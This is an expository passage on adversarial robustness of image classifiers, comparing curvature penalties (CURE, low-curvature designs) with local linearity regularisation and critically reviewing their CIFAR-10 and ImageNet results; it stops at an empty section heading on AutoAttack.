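The extra training also made the choice of attack matter less. At radius 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network was 38.0% accurate under FGSM and 0.2% accurate under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called this somewhat paradoxical, because the network is harder to fool but a simple attack on it works almost as well as a complex one. They also disputed the 2014 view that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear", arguing that a more linear loss is beneficial.

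To see why curvature might matter, approximate the loss near an image by a quadratic function. Let $c$ be the rise in loss that causes a misclassification, $g$ the input gradient, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$. The Euclidean length of the smallest successful perturbation $r^*$ is then at least

$$\|r^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. Suppose that $c$ and $\|g\|$ are both 1. The distance approaches 1 as $\nu$ approaches zero, and it falls to 1/2 at $\nu = 4$ and 1/3 at $\nu = 12$. It shrinks because upward curvature makes the loss rise faster than its linear approximation, so a smaller perturbation reaches the misclassification threshold.

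### The CURE penalty

Lower curvature might have been only a side effect of adversarial training. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly, in a method they called CURE. Their starting point was the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$, which equals the average of $\|Hz\|^2$ over random directions $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Computing $H$ itself would take too long, but the change in the gradient over a short distance $h$ gives an approximation:

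$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x \ell(x)}{h}$$

The distance $h$ should not be too short. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of its logits are zero almost everywhere. A larger $h$ measures how the gradient changes between pieces, which is what affects an attack.

Averaging over many random directions would need another backward pass for each one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a single direction in which curvature is usually high, the sign of the input gradient scaled to length 1. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 on average before adversarial training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The penalty is then

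$$\big\|\nabla_x \ell(x+hz)-\nabla_x \ell(x)\big\|_2^2, \qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x))\|_2}$$

The point $x+hz$ lies on the same line as the FGSM example. FGSM training lowers the loss at a point on this line, while CURE makes the loss gradient at $x+hz$ match the gradient at the original image. A network can therefore no longer satisfy the objective with a steep slope at the image that reverses a short distance away.

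The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, with PGD taking 20 steps at radius 8/255:

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unchanged images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide network, unchanged images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide network, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE gave substantial robustness without training on adversarial examples, though it was 4 to 7 points behind adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked the wide network for gradient masking. Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker, leaving 44.5%.

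CURE's penalty takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack, and CURE needs only 20 epochs on a network that has already been trained normally. But each update is slower because, as with an input-gradient penalty, the optimiser must also differentiate the penalty's gradients with respect to the weights. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) later measured about 500 seconds per epoch for both CURE and adversarial training with three PGD steps, and about 100 seconds for ordinary training, in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*.

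### A straight slope can still be steep

The bound on $\|r^*\|$ also shows why low curvature alone does not make a network robust. With zero curvature, the distance to a misclassification is $c/\|g\|$. For $c = 1$ and a slope of 5, this distance is 0.2, smaller than the 1/3 in the earlier case with a slope of 1 and a curvature of 12.

Srinivas and colleagues separated the effects of slope and curvature by dividing one by the other:

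$$C(x) = \frac{\|H\|_2}{\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\|H\|_2$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of $H$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without this normalisation, halving the loss everywhere would halve its curvature without changing its shape.

They built networks with low normalised curvature by replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{\beta x}}{2}$$

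This activation is close to a ReLU when $\beta$ is large and approaches the line $x/2$ as $\beta$ goes to zero. The sharpness $\beta$ is trainable and unrelated to the weight $\beta$ in TRADES. The training loss penalises a large $\beta$, and further constraints limit how much each layer can stretch its input, because stretching in early layers magnifies the curvature of later ones. The method needs no adversarial attack during training and takes about 1.6 times as long as ordinary training.

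They compared several methods on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. The attack was PGD with a Euclidean limit of 0.2:

| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 16.1% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 17.7% |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4% | 16.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 38.1% |
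| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 45.0% |

Two methods reduced curvature by about three quarters while leaving the slope roughly the same, and robust accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. Curvature mattered more once the slope was small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty raised robust accuracy from 38.1% to 42.7%, even though the gradients became slightly larger.

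These results weaken the claim that CURE works by lowering curvature. CURE also more than halved the length of the gradient. In this comparison, it was about as robust as the gradient penalty, and its gradients were the same length, but its curvature was somewhat higher. However, the perturbations were very small, and curvature should matter more over longer distances. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, nearly nine times the limit used here.

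The loss also cannot be both steep and perfectly linear around an image that the network classifies confidently, because cross-entropy cannot fall below zero. Suppose the loss at an image is 0.1 and the Taylor expansion predicts that a perturbation $\delta$ will raise it by 2. For the opposite perturbation, $-\delta$, the expansion predicts a loss of −1.9. The true loss is at least zero, so the prediction is off by at least 1.9. Qin and colleagues derive a related bound under some approximations, and conclude that penalising the local linearity measure alongside the ordinary loss can be enough to limit the slope. Penalising normalised curvature does not limit the slope in this way, because the same amount of bending counts for less where the slope is steeper.

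Other researchers limit both slope and curvature by design. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes networks in which no layer can increase the Euclidean distance between two inputs, so the network's slope is at most 1. Its curvature is then at most the sum of the curvature bounds for its layers. Training can penalise this sum to enlarge the radius within which the network is provably robust.

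### What each penalty can miss

The number of gradient computations below includes the one that updates the weights:

| Term | What it penalises | Attack or search in training | Gradients per batch | Can masking satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM term | Loss at one perturbed image | One step | 2 | Yes |
| Logit pairing | Distance between clean and attacked logits | Multi-step attack | One per step, plus the update | Yes, as in the released networks |
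| TRADES | Difference between clean and attacked predictions | Multi-step attack | 11 on CIFAR-10 | Yes, if the attack misses the worst perturbation |
| CURE | Change of gradient along one direction | None | 2, plus a slower update | Yes, if the loss bends elsewhere |
| Low-curvature design | Sharpness of units and stretching by layers | None | 1 | Less easily, but a steep slope satisfies it |
| LLR | Gap between the loss and its Taylor expansion, and the predicted change | Search for the largest gap | About 4 with 2 search steps | Yes, if the search misses the gap |

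In the earlier one-pixel example of masking, CURE misses the sharp upward turn in the loss on the right, at $\delta = 0.2$. The gradient points left, where the slope is the same everywhere, so CURE compares two identical gradients and its penalty is zero.

LLR searches the whole ball for the largest gap between the loss and its Taylor expansion. On this curve, the largest gap is 4.0, at $\delta = 1$. The search starts from a random point, and gradient steps reach that gap whenever the point is to the right of 0.2, which happens 40% of the time. PGD with a random start would find the high loss just as often. LLR's advantage over CURE here comes from searching beyond the gradient direction, which is also why it still needs an inner optimisation.

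## How does local linearity regularisation work?

Qin and colleagues first studied how ordinary adversarial training affects the loss surface. They trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 five times at radius 8/255, varying only the number of PGD steps in the attack. Throughout training, they measured how far the loss departed from its first-order Taylor expansion.

### Gamma and the number of attack steps

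For a single perturbation $\delta$, the gap between the loss and its Taylor expansion is

$$g(\delta; x) = \big|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x)\big|$$

The local linearity measure is the largest gap in the ball:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\delta \in B(\epsilon)} g(\delta; x)$$

A large $\gamma$ means that the loss is far from linear, despite the measure's name. Because $\gamma$ uses the absolute value of the gap, it doesn't matter whether the loss is above or below its tangent plane.

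Qin and colleagues estimated the maximum with 50 steps of PGD, using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate. This estimate can fall below the true maximum but cannot exceed it. They measured robust accuracy with an attack that targets each wrong class in turn, using 200 steps and 20 random starts. The attack counts as successful if any attempt works.

| PGD steps in training | Order of magnitude of $\gamma$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
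|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

Between two and four steps, $\gamma$ falls about a hundredfold and robust accuracy rises from zero to 46%. Going from four steps to sixteen adds only 0.2 points.

Five networks cannot show whether linearity makes a network robust or merely accompanies robustness. A loss that is low throughout the ball has little room to curve, so a small $\gamma$ might be a by-product of robustness. The timing of the collapse in single-step training gives some further evidence. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tracked the angle between the input gradients before and after the attack step during FGSM training. The gradients began to diverge around batch 3,775, but accuracy under FGSM and under PGD visibly separated only around batch 3,825.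 The loss therefore became nonlinear before the network lost its robustness, although something else could have caused both.

### A bound on the rise in loss

Qin and colleagues justified penalising $\gamma$ with a short proposition. For every perturbation in the ball,

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)| \;\le\; |\delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon,x)$$

To prove it, add and subtract the change that the gradient predicts:

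$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x) = \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x) + \big[\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x)\big]$$

The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the absolute value of the bracket is $g(\delta;x)$, which is at most $\gamma$. The proof requires only that the loss has a gradient at $x$. One reviewer called the result trivial in the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper. The result is trivial, but it separates two ways a small perturbation can do harm.

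Suppose an attacker can change one pixel value by an amount $d$ between −0.1 and 0.1, and this changes the loss by $bd + cd^2$. The gradient predicts a change of $bd$, so the gap is $|c|d^2$.

| $b$ | $c$ | Predicted rise at $d=0.1$ | $\gamma$ | Actual rise at $d=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With $b=20$ and $c=0$, the loss is a steep straight line. FGSM finds the worst point in one step, and a gradient penalty would discourage the slope. With $b=0$ and $c=200$, the loss rises by just as much, but the gradient at the image is zero. FGSM does not move and a gradient penalty has no effect, so the danger shows up only in $\gamma$. Srinivas and colleagues called this an illusion of robustness, because the small gradient protects against very small perturbations but grows quickly nearby. With $b=1$ and $c=10$,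 the slope and the gap are both small, and no permitted change can raise the loss by more than 0.2.

For a whole image, the largest change that the gradient can predict is $\epsilon\|\nabla_x \ell\|_1$. The loss in the ball is therefore never higher than

$$\ell(x) + \epsilon\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1 + \gamma(\epsilon,x)$$

If this total is below $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, the correct class has a probability above one half everywhere in the ball, so no attack within the ball can succeed. In practice, the search for $\gamma$ may miss the largest gap, so this is not a guarantee.

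*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves robustness under a similar pair of conditions. A ReLU network is guaranteed to be robust around an image that lies far from both the edge of its linear piece and the decision boundary. Training to increase both distances enlarges the pieces around the training images. Being far from the edge of a piece is a much stricter condition than having a small $\gamma$.

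### The training objective

Local linearity regularisation (LLR) adds both parts of the bound to the ordinary loss:

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x) + \mu\,\big|\delta_{LLR}^\top \nabla_x \ell(x)\big|$$

Here $\delta_{LLR}$ is the perturbation with the largest gap, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the two penalties. Qin and colleagues chose the weights by trying a range of values. On CIFAR-10 they used 2 for the ordinary loss, 4 for $\lambda$ and 3 for $\mu$. On ImageNet at radius 4/255 they used 3, 3 and 6, which weights the slope penalty more heavily.

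The slope penalty is weaker than the bound seems to require, because it measures the predicted change along only one perturbation, while the bound has to hold for all of them. A NeurIPS reviewer asked why the objective did not penalise the length of the whole gradient instead.

The slope penalty can miss part of the slope because the search for the largest gap may leave some pixels at random values. Suppose changing two pixels by $d_1$ and $d_2$ changes the loss by $20d_1 + 200d_2^2$, with both changes again limited to 0.1. The loss can rise by at most 4.0, half of it from the slope. But the gap depends only on $d_2$, so the search moves $d_2$ to its limit and leaves $d_1$ at its random starting value. The slope penalty, $20|d_1|$, is then 1.0 on average instead of 2.0. With thousands of pixels, the random contributions would mostly cancel and the penalty would miss far more of the slope.

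This problem does not arise in a linear classifier with two classes, because the gap and the slope both depend on the same weighted sum of the changes to the input. The perturbation with the largest gap is therefore the FGSM perturbation or its exact opposite, and the penalty equals the full $\epsilon\|\nabla_x \ell\|_1$. For a deep network, the penalty works well if the loss curves most in the directions where it is steep. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that these directions overlap almost completely after adversarial training but only partly before it, so the penalty may be least reliable early in training.

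Another reviewer asked why LLR minimises an upper bound on the rise in loss when PGD training minimises the loss under attack directly. The difference matters when the inner search is weak. Curvature in the loss surface can make a short attack miss the worst perturbation, which lowers the adversarial training loss, but the same curvature raises the LLR penalty if the search finds it.

### Searching for the largest gap

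For each batch, training goes through four steps:

1. Compute the loss and the input gradient at each clean image.
2. Choose a random starting perturbation, with every pixel value changed by an amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
3. Take a few Adam steps that increase the gap $g(\delta;x)$, clipping the perturbation to the ball after each one.
4. Compute both penalties at the final perturbation, add them to the ordinary loss, and update the weights.

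(The published pseudocode subtracts each search step, which would shrink the gap if taken literally.)

The search needs the gradient of the gap with respect to the perturbation:

$$\nabla_\delta\, g(\delta;x) = \pm\big(\nabla_x \ell(x+\delta) - \nabla_x \ell(x)\big)$$

The sign is positive when the loss lies above its tangent plane and negative when it lies below. The search follows the difference between the input gradients at the perturbed and original images, whereas PGD follows the input gradient at the perturbed image. The difference is zero at the original image, so the search has to start somewhere else. CURE penalises the length of the same difference at a single fixed point.

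Adam's first step changes each pixel value by the full step size, in the direction of the gradient's sign. Qin and colleagues used a step size of 0.1. If this is in the same units as the radius of 8/255, it is more than three times as large, so the first step moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its permitted range. In that case, the search starts at a random point but then stays at or near the corners of the cube, where large gaps are likely but not certain.

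On ImageNet at radius 4/255, Qin and colleagues used two search steps for LLR and 30 attack steps for the adversarial training they compared it with. At radius 16/255, they used 10 search steps. On CIFAR-10, they used 10 or 15, depending on the network. This is more than the seven attack steps Mądry and colleagues used, so it is doubtful that LLR saves computation on that dataset. Each weight update also takes longer than in adversarial training, because both penalties require double backpropagation.

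They also increased the radius gradually, over the first 15 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the first 20 on ImageNet at 4/255. For radius 16/255, they report increasing it over 90 epochs but training for only 55, so either at least one of these numbers is wrong or the network never trained at the full radius.

Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations using their average and spread over the current batch. Perturbing the images changes these statistics, so the clean and perturbed losses would come from slightly different functions, and the different rescaling would cause part of the gap between them. Qin and colleagues avoided this by using the clean batch's statistics for both losses.

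### Why the networks use softplus

Qin and colleagues replaced ReLUs with softplus units, $\log(1+e^z)$, because they considered LLR valid only for a smooth loss. The bound does not need this, since a ReLU network has a gradient at almost every image. Smoothness matters more for the weight update, which requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so its derivative with respect to the weights is zero wherever it exists. The weight update therefore doesn't account for units that are about to switch on or off, although these switches bend the logits. The slope of a softplus unit rises gradually from 0 to 1, so the update can include the effect of changes in slope.

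Smooth units also help ordinary adversarial training. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020), the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at radius 4/255 against a single-step attack with a random start. Its accuracy under 200-step PGD was 33.0%. They then kept the ReLUs in the forward pass but used the slope of a sharper softplus, $\tfrac{1}{10}\log(1+e^{10z})$, in parts of the backward pass:

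| Where the smooth slope replaced the ReLU slope | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight update only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Attack and weight update | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Using the softplus in the forward pass as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. The better weight updates helped more than the stronger attack. Xie and colleagues got these gains without a linearity penalty, so some of an LLR network's robustness may come from its softplus units. To separate the two effects, Qin and colleagues also trained their CIFAR-10 baselines with softplus.

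### Is gamma enough by itself?

Qin and colleagues argued that for cross-entropy, penalising $\gamma$ alongside the ordinary loss is nearly enough, because steepness and curvature come together.

Their argument approximates the loss by a quadratic function:

$$\ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta + e(\delta)$$

Here $e(\delta)$ is the error of the approximation and $G$ is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. To obtain $G$, replace the network with its own linear approximation at $x$, keep the softmax and cross-entropy on top, and take the second derivatives of the result. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), by Qin's co-author James Martens, derives the matrix in this way for second derivatives with respect to the weights. For cross-entropy,

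$$G = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

where $p$ contains the class probabilities and $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels.

Let $\Delta z = J\delta$ be the predicted changes in the logits, and let $\overline{\Delta z} = \sum_i p_i \Delta z_i$ be their average, weighted by the class probabilities. The predicted change in the loss is

$$\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x) = \overline{\Delta z} - \Delta z_y$$

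The loss rises if the logit of the correct class $y$ rises by less than the average. The curvature term is the variance of the logit changes:

$$\delta^\top G\,\delta = \sum_i p_i\big(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z}\big)^2$$

None of the terms in this sum is negative, and the one for the correct class equals $p_y$ times the square of the predicted change in the loss. The curvature is therefore at least that large. Half the curvature is also at most $\gamma + |e(\delta)|$, by the quadratic approximation, so

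$$|\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\big(\gamma(\epsilon,x) + |e(\delta)|\big)}$$

Qin and colleagues reached the same inequality by factoring the matrix. It implies that wherever the loss is steep, the softmax also curves it, because the slope and the curvature both come from changing the correct logit relative to the others.

If the error is negligible, an image with $p_y = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ has a predicted change of at most 0.47. Its loss starts at 0.105 and can rise to at most 0.68, just below the 0.693 at which misclassification becomes possible. If $p_y$ is only 0.01, the same $\gamma$ allows a predicted change of 4.5, a bound too loose to be of much use. A low $\gamma$ therefore protects an image only if training on the ordinary loss has already led the network to classify it with some confidence.

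The error $e(\delta)$ is the weak point of the argument. The Gauss–Newton matrix, as *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) explains, leaves out the second derivatives of the network itself. The missing part is

$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla_x^2 f_i(x)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This part is small if the network is confident and correct at the image, since $p_i - y_i$ is then close to zero. But the approximation also omits all higher-order terms, and a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ may be far too large for a quadratic function to describe. The sharp bends that cause gradient masking come largely from the network, so the error may be largest in the networks that LLR most needs to correct.

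The earlier argument that cross-entropy cannot fall below zero at the opposite perturbation needs no approximation. In general form, it gives

$$|\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell(x)| \;\le\; \ell(x) + \gamma(\epsilon,x)$$

For the image with $p_y = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this limits the predicted change to 0.21 and the loss under attack to 0.41. This limit is tighter than 0.47 and holds for any network. The inequality of Qin and colleagues becomes tighter only when $\gamma$ is very small, because their limit shrinks towards zero if both $\gamma$ and the error do, whereas this one never falls below the ordinary loss.

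Together, the inequality and the original bound imply that the loss in the ball never exceeds $2\ell(x) + 2\gamma$, so in principle lowering the ordinary loss and $\gamma$ is enough to limit it. Qin and colleagues still got better results with the slope penalty included, especially on ImageNet. This may be because the ordinary loss remains high on many ImageNet photographs, which allows a steep slope.

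### How "too linear" and "more linear" fit together

The diagnosis of Goodfellow and colleagues and the remedy of LLR can both be right, because linear logits do not make a linear loss.

LLR would heavily penalise even some linear classifiers. For example, suppose a two-class linear classifier has a margin of 2 on an image, and an attacker can shift that margin by up to 3. The logistic loss is 0.127 before the attack and 1.313 after it, when the margin has fallen to −1. The linear estimate of the loss under attack, computed from the gradient, is only 0.485, which leaves a gap of 0.829 for LLR to penalise.

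Different margins and shifts give very different values of $\gamma$:

| Margin | Largest shift | Loss at the image | Loss under attack | Gradient's prediction | $\gamma$ | Still correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.127 | 1.313 | 0.485 | 0.829 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.127 | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 10 | 3 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.598 | 0.744 | 0.733 | 0.011 | No |
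| −5 | 3 | 5.007 | 8.000 | 7.987 | 0.100 | No |

With a margin of 2, reducing the shift from 3 to 0.5 makes the classifier robust and lowers $\gamma$ by a factor of more than fifty. Raising the margin to 10 while keeping the shift at 3 also makes it robust and lowers $\gamma$ even more. In both cases the loss becomes nearly linear because it becomes nearly flat.

The remaining two cases have a low $\gamma$ but are not robust. At a margin of −5, the classifier is confidently wrong, and the loss is steep and almost linear. The largest gap there occurs when the perturbation *raises* the margin. With a margin of 0.2 and a shift of 0.3, the loss is nearly linear and fairly flat, but it starts so close to 0.693 that even a small rise changes the prediction. The ordinary loss has to rule out both cases. Robustness therefore requires a loss that is low at the image, nearly linear across the ball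 and nearly flat.

A linear classifier cannot achieve this by rescaling its weights, because the margin and the shift change in proportion. Dividing the weights by ten gives the earlier case with a margin of 0.2, where the attack still succeeds. Multiplying them by five gives a margin of 10 and a shift of 15, and $\gamma$ rises to about 5. The classifier needs different weights that increase the margin relative to the shift, and for some tasks no such weights exist. A network with hidden layers can also keep its logits almost constant near each training image and change them further away.

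You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, prove an inequality that makes the connection between a linear loss and stable logits more precise. As a function of the logits, cross-entropy has a curvature of at most 1/2. If a perturbation changes the logits by a vector $\Delta f$, then

$$\ell(x+\delta) \;\le\; \ell(x) + \Delta f^\top(p-y) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta f\|_2^2$$

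When the logits are exactly linear in the pixels, the middle term is the change that the gradient predicts, so $\gamma$ is at most a quarter of the largest $\|\Delta f\|_2^2$ in the ball. In the example with a margin of 2, the attack could lower one logit and raise the other by 1.5 each. The inequality then limits $\gamma$ to 1.125, compared with its true value of 0.829. For a classifier with linear logits, keeping the logits stable is therefore enough to make the loss nearly linear, but it isn't necessary, as the case with a margin of 10 shows.

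At the end of their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues also called for training methods that produce models "whose behavior is more locally stable". They expected such models to be less linear. LLR measures the same stability, but within the ball, where a nearly constant function is also nearly linear. Since $\gamma$ describes only the loss, we cannot tell from a low value whether the logits of a trained network have become more or less linear over longer distances.

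## What did the experiments on local linearity regularisation show, and have the results lasted?

Qin and colleagues tested LLR on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and tuned their attacks to lower accuracy as far as possible. They used attacks that raise a wrong class's logit relative to the correct one, because these fooled the network on more images than attacks that raise the cross-entropy. At each step, the untargeted version raises the logit of whichever wrong class currently has the highest. The multi-targeted version, which they had also used to compare different numbers of PGD steps, targets every wrong class in turn. On CIFAR-10 it takes up to 36,000 gradient steps per image.

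They also retrained the rival methods with the same architecture, softplus units and a similar learning rate schedule. Under the multi-targeted attack, the published CURE network had an accuracy of 37.6%, while their retrained version reached 45.4%. They attributed most of the gains from retraining to the learning rate schedule.

### A narrow lead on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracies at radius 8/255 for a wide network with 40 layers. The sign attack takes 20 FGSM-like steps.

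| Training | Units | Clean | Sign attack | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 85.6% | 56.3% | 52.3% | 46.9% |
| Adversarial training | Softplus | 85.3% | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| CURE | Softplus | 84.5% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| TRADES | ReLU | 86.3% | 53.4% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| TRADES | Softplus | 88.1% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| LLR | Softplus | 86.3% | 56.4% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

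LLR has the highest accuracy only under the multi-targeted attack. Adversarial training with softplus does slightly better under the other two, but its accuracy falls 5.5 points when the attack changes from untargeted to multi-targeted, while LLR's falls 2.1. Qin and colleagues suggested that LLR's accuracy falls less because its loss is closer to linear, so a stronger attack can increase that loss less. But the accuracy of TRADES with softplus falls only 1.1 points without a linearity penalty, so a small drop is weak evidence for this explanation.

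Replacing ReLU with softplus raised the multi-targeted accuracy of adversarial training by 2.9 points and slightly lowered that of TRADES. Without a figure for LLR with ReLUs, we can't tell how much of LLR's robustness comes from the activation function.

LLR's lead over the best retrained rival, TRADES with ReLUs, is two percentage points, or about 200 of the 10,000 test images. The original TRADES network, which has 34 layers but is wider, did better than either retrained version, with 52.58% accuracy under the same attack. LLR reached 52.81%, but the difference of 23 images is too small to rank the methods. Qin and colleagues claimed only to match the state of the art on CIFAR-10.

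Part of the larger gap to the softplus TRADES network may come from the chosen trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. That network had 88.1% clean accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the original. The earlier experiments with different TRADES weights showed that lowering clean accuracy by about three points can raise robust accuracy by about two. LLR still compares well with the original network, since it was 1.4 points more accurate on clean images and about equally robust.

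### A clearer lead on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Qin and colleagues used a ResNet-152 and the first 1,000 test images. They compared LLR with adversarial training and with a denoising network, whose extra layers smooth out noise in the hidden activations. They also tried TRADES but could not get competitive results from it. The last column gives the share of attacks that made the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, so lower is better.

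| Radius | Training | Attack or search steps in training | Clean accuracy | Untargeted accuracy | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | Denoising network | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | LLR | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| 16/255 | Adversarial training | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | Denoising network | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
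| 16/255 | LLR | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

At radius 4/255, LLR was 7.3 points more robust than adversarial training and also more accurate on clean images. With 1,000 images, the sampling error of such a difference is about two points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The evaluation left out the multi-targeted attack because trying all 1,000 classes could take days even on 50 graphics processors. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the accuracy of adversarial training more than that of LLR, so leaving it out probably did not favour LLR.

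The advantage disappeared at radius 16/255. All three networks classified fewer than 8% of the attacked images correctly, and LLR's clean accuracy was 13 to 16 points lower than that of the other two, which were published networks rather than retrained ones. Qin and colleagues suspected that the radius was too large for the task to make sense. In a photograph of a bobsled, for example, the attack made changes a person would notice, removing the kerb beside the track and leaving faint shapes on the white background. The large radius may explain why every method did badly, but not why LLR's clean accuracy was so much lower.

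### How much faster is LLR?

At radius 4/255, training took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training, on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. The fivefold speed-up holds for this pair of networks, but it depends on the baseline's use of 30 attack steps.

Adversarial training with 30 steps computes 31 gradients per batch. If nearly all of the 36 hours went to computing gradients, adversarial training with five steps, which computes six gradients per batch, would take about seven hours, about as long as LLR did. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with different numbers of PGD steps, four steps gave almost the same robust accuracy as sixteen. Qin and colleagues argue that ImageNet often needs many steps to avoid gradient masking, but they did not report a baseline with around five steps.

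"Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" gives no training times for CIFAR-10, where LLR used at least 10 search steps, so the evidence for faster training comes only from ImageNet at one perturbation radius.

### Which part of the penalty mattered?

To see whether LLR prevents gradient masking when the inner search is short, Qin and colleagues trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with only one or two search steps. They left out the slope penalty, so the objective contained only the ordinary loss and $\gamma$. The table also includes two networks from a separate experiment on the slope penalty. Both presumably used the ten search steps that are usual for this architecture.

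| Training | Steps | Clean accuracy | Multi-targeted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 2 | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| $\gamma$ penalty | 1 | 93.0% | 1.6% |
| $\gamma$ penalty | 2 | 90.5% | 44.5% |
| $\gamma$ penalty | 10 | 84.8% | 49.4% |
| $\gamma$ and slope penalties | 10 | 86.8% | 51.1% |

With two steps, adversarial training gave no protection, whereas the $\gamma$ penalty gave 44.5% accuracy under attack. On the test images, the two-step LLR network had values of $\gamma$ similar to those of a network adversarially trained with 20 steps. The two-step comparison is the best evidence in the paper that penalising nonlinearity prevents masking, because both methods used the same number of steps to search the ball.

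The two-step result is weaker evidence about computation. Adversarial training with four steps had reached 45.9% on a slightly wider network. It computes five gradients per batch, while two-step LLR computes about four and has a slower weight update. Clean accuracy differed more notably, at 90.5% for two-step LLR and 87.7% for four-step adversarial training.

One search step was not enough. The network's clean accuracy of 93.0% suggests that the penalty hardly constrained it. A single step can miss the largest gap, just as FGSM can miss the highest loss.

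The slope penalty added 1.8 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 points on ImageNet. Without it, the ImageNet network reached 41.3% robust accuracy, only 1.6 points above adversarial training, a difference of 16 images out of 1,000 and well within sampling error. Most of LLR's lead on ImageNet therefore depended on the slope penalty, which targets steepness rather than curvature. Qin and colleagues did not report a test with the slope penalty but without the linearity term $\gamma$, so it is unclear how much linearity contributed to the ImageNet result.

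### An independent test with AutoAttack

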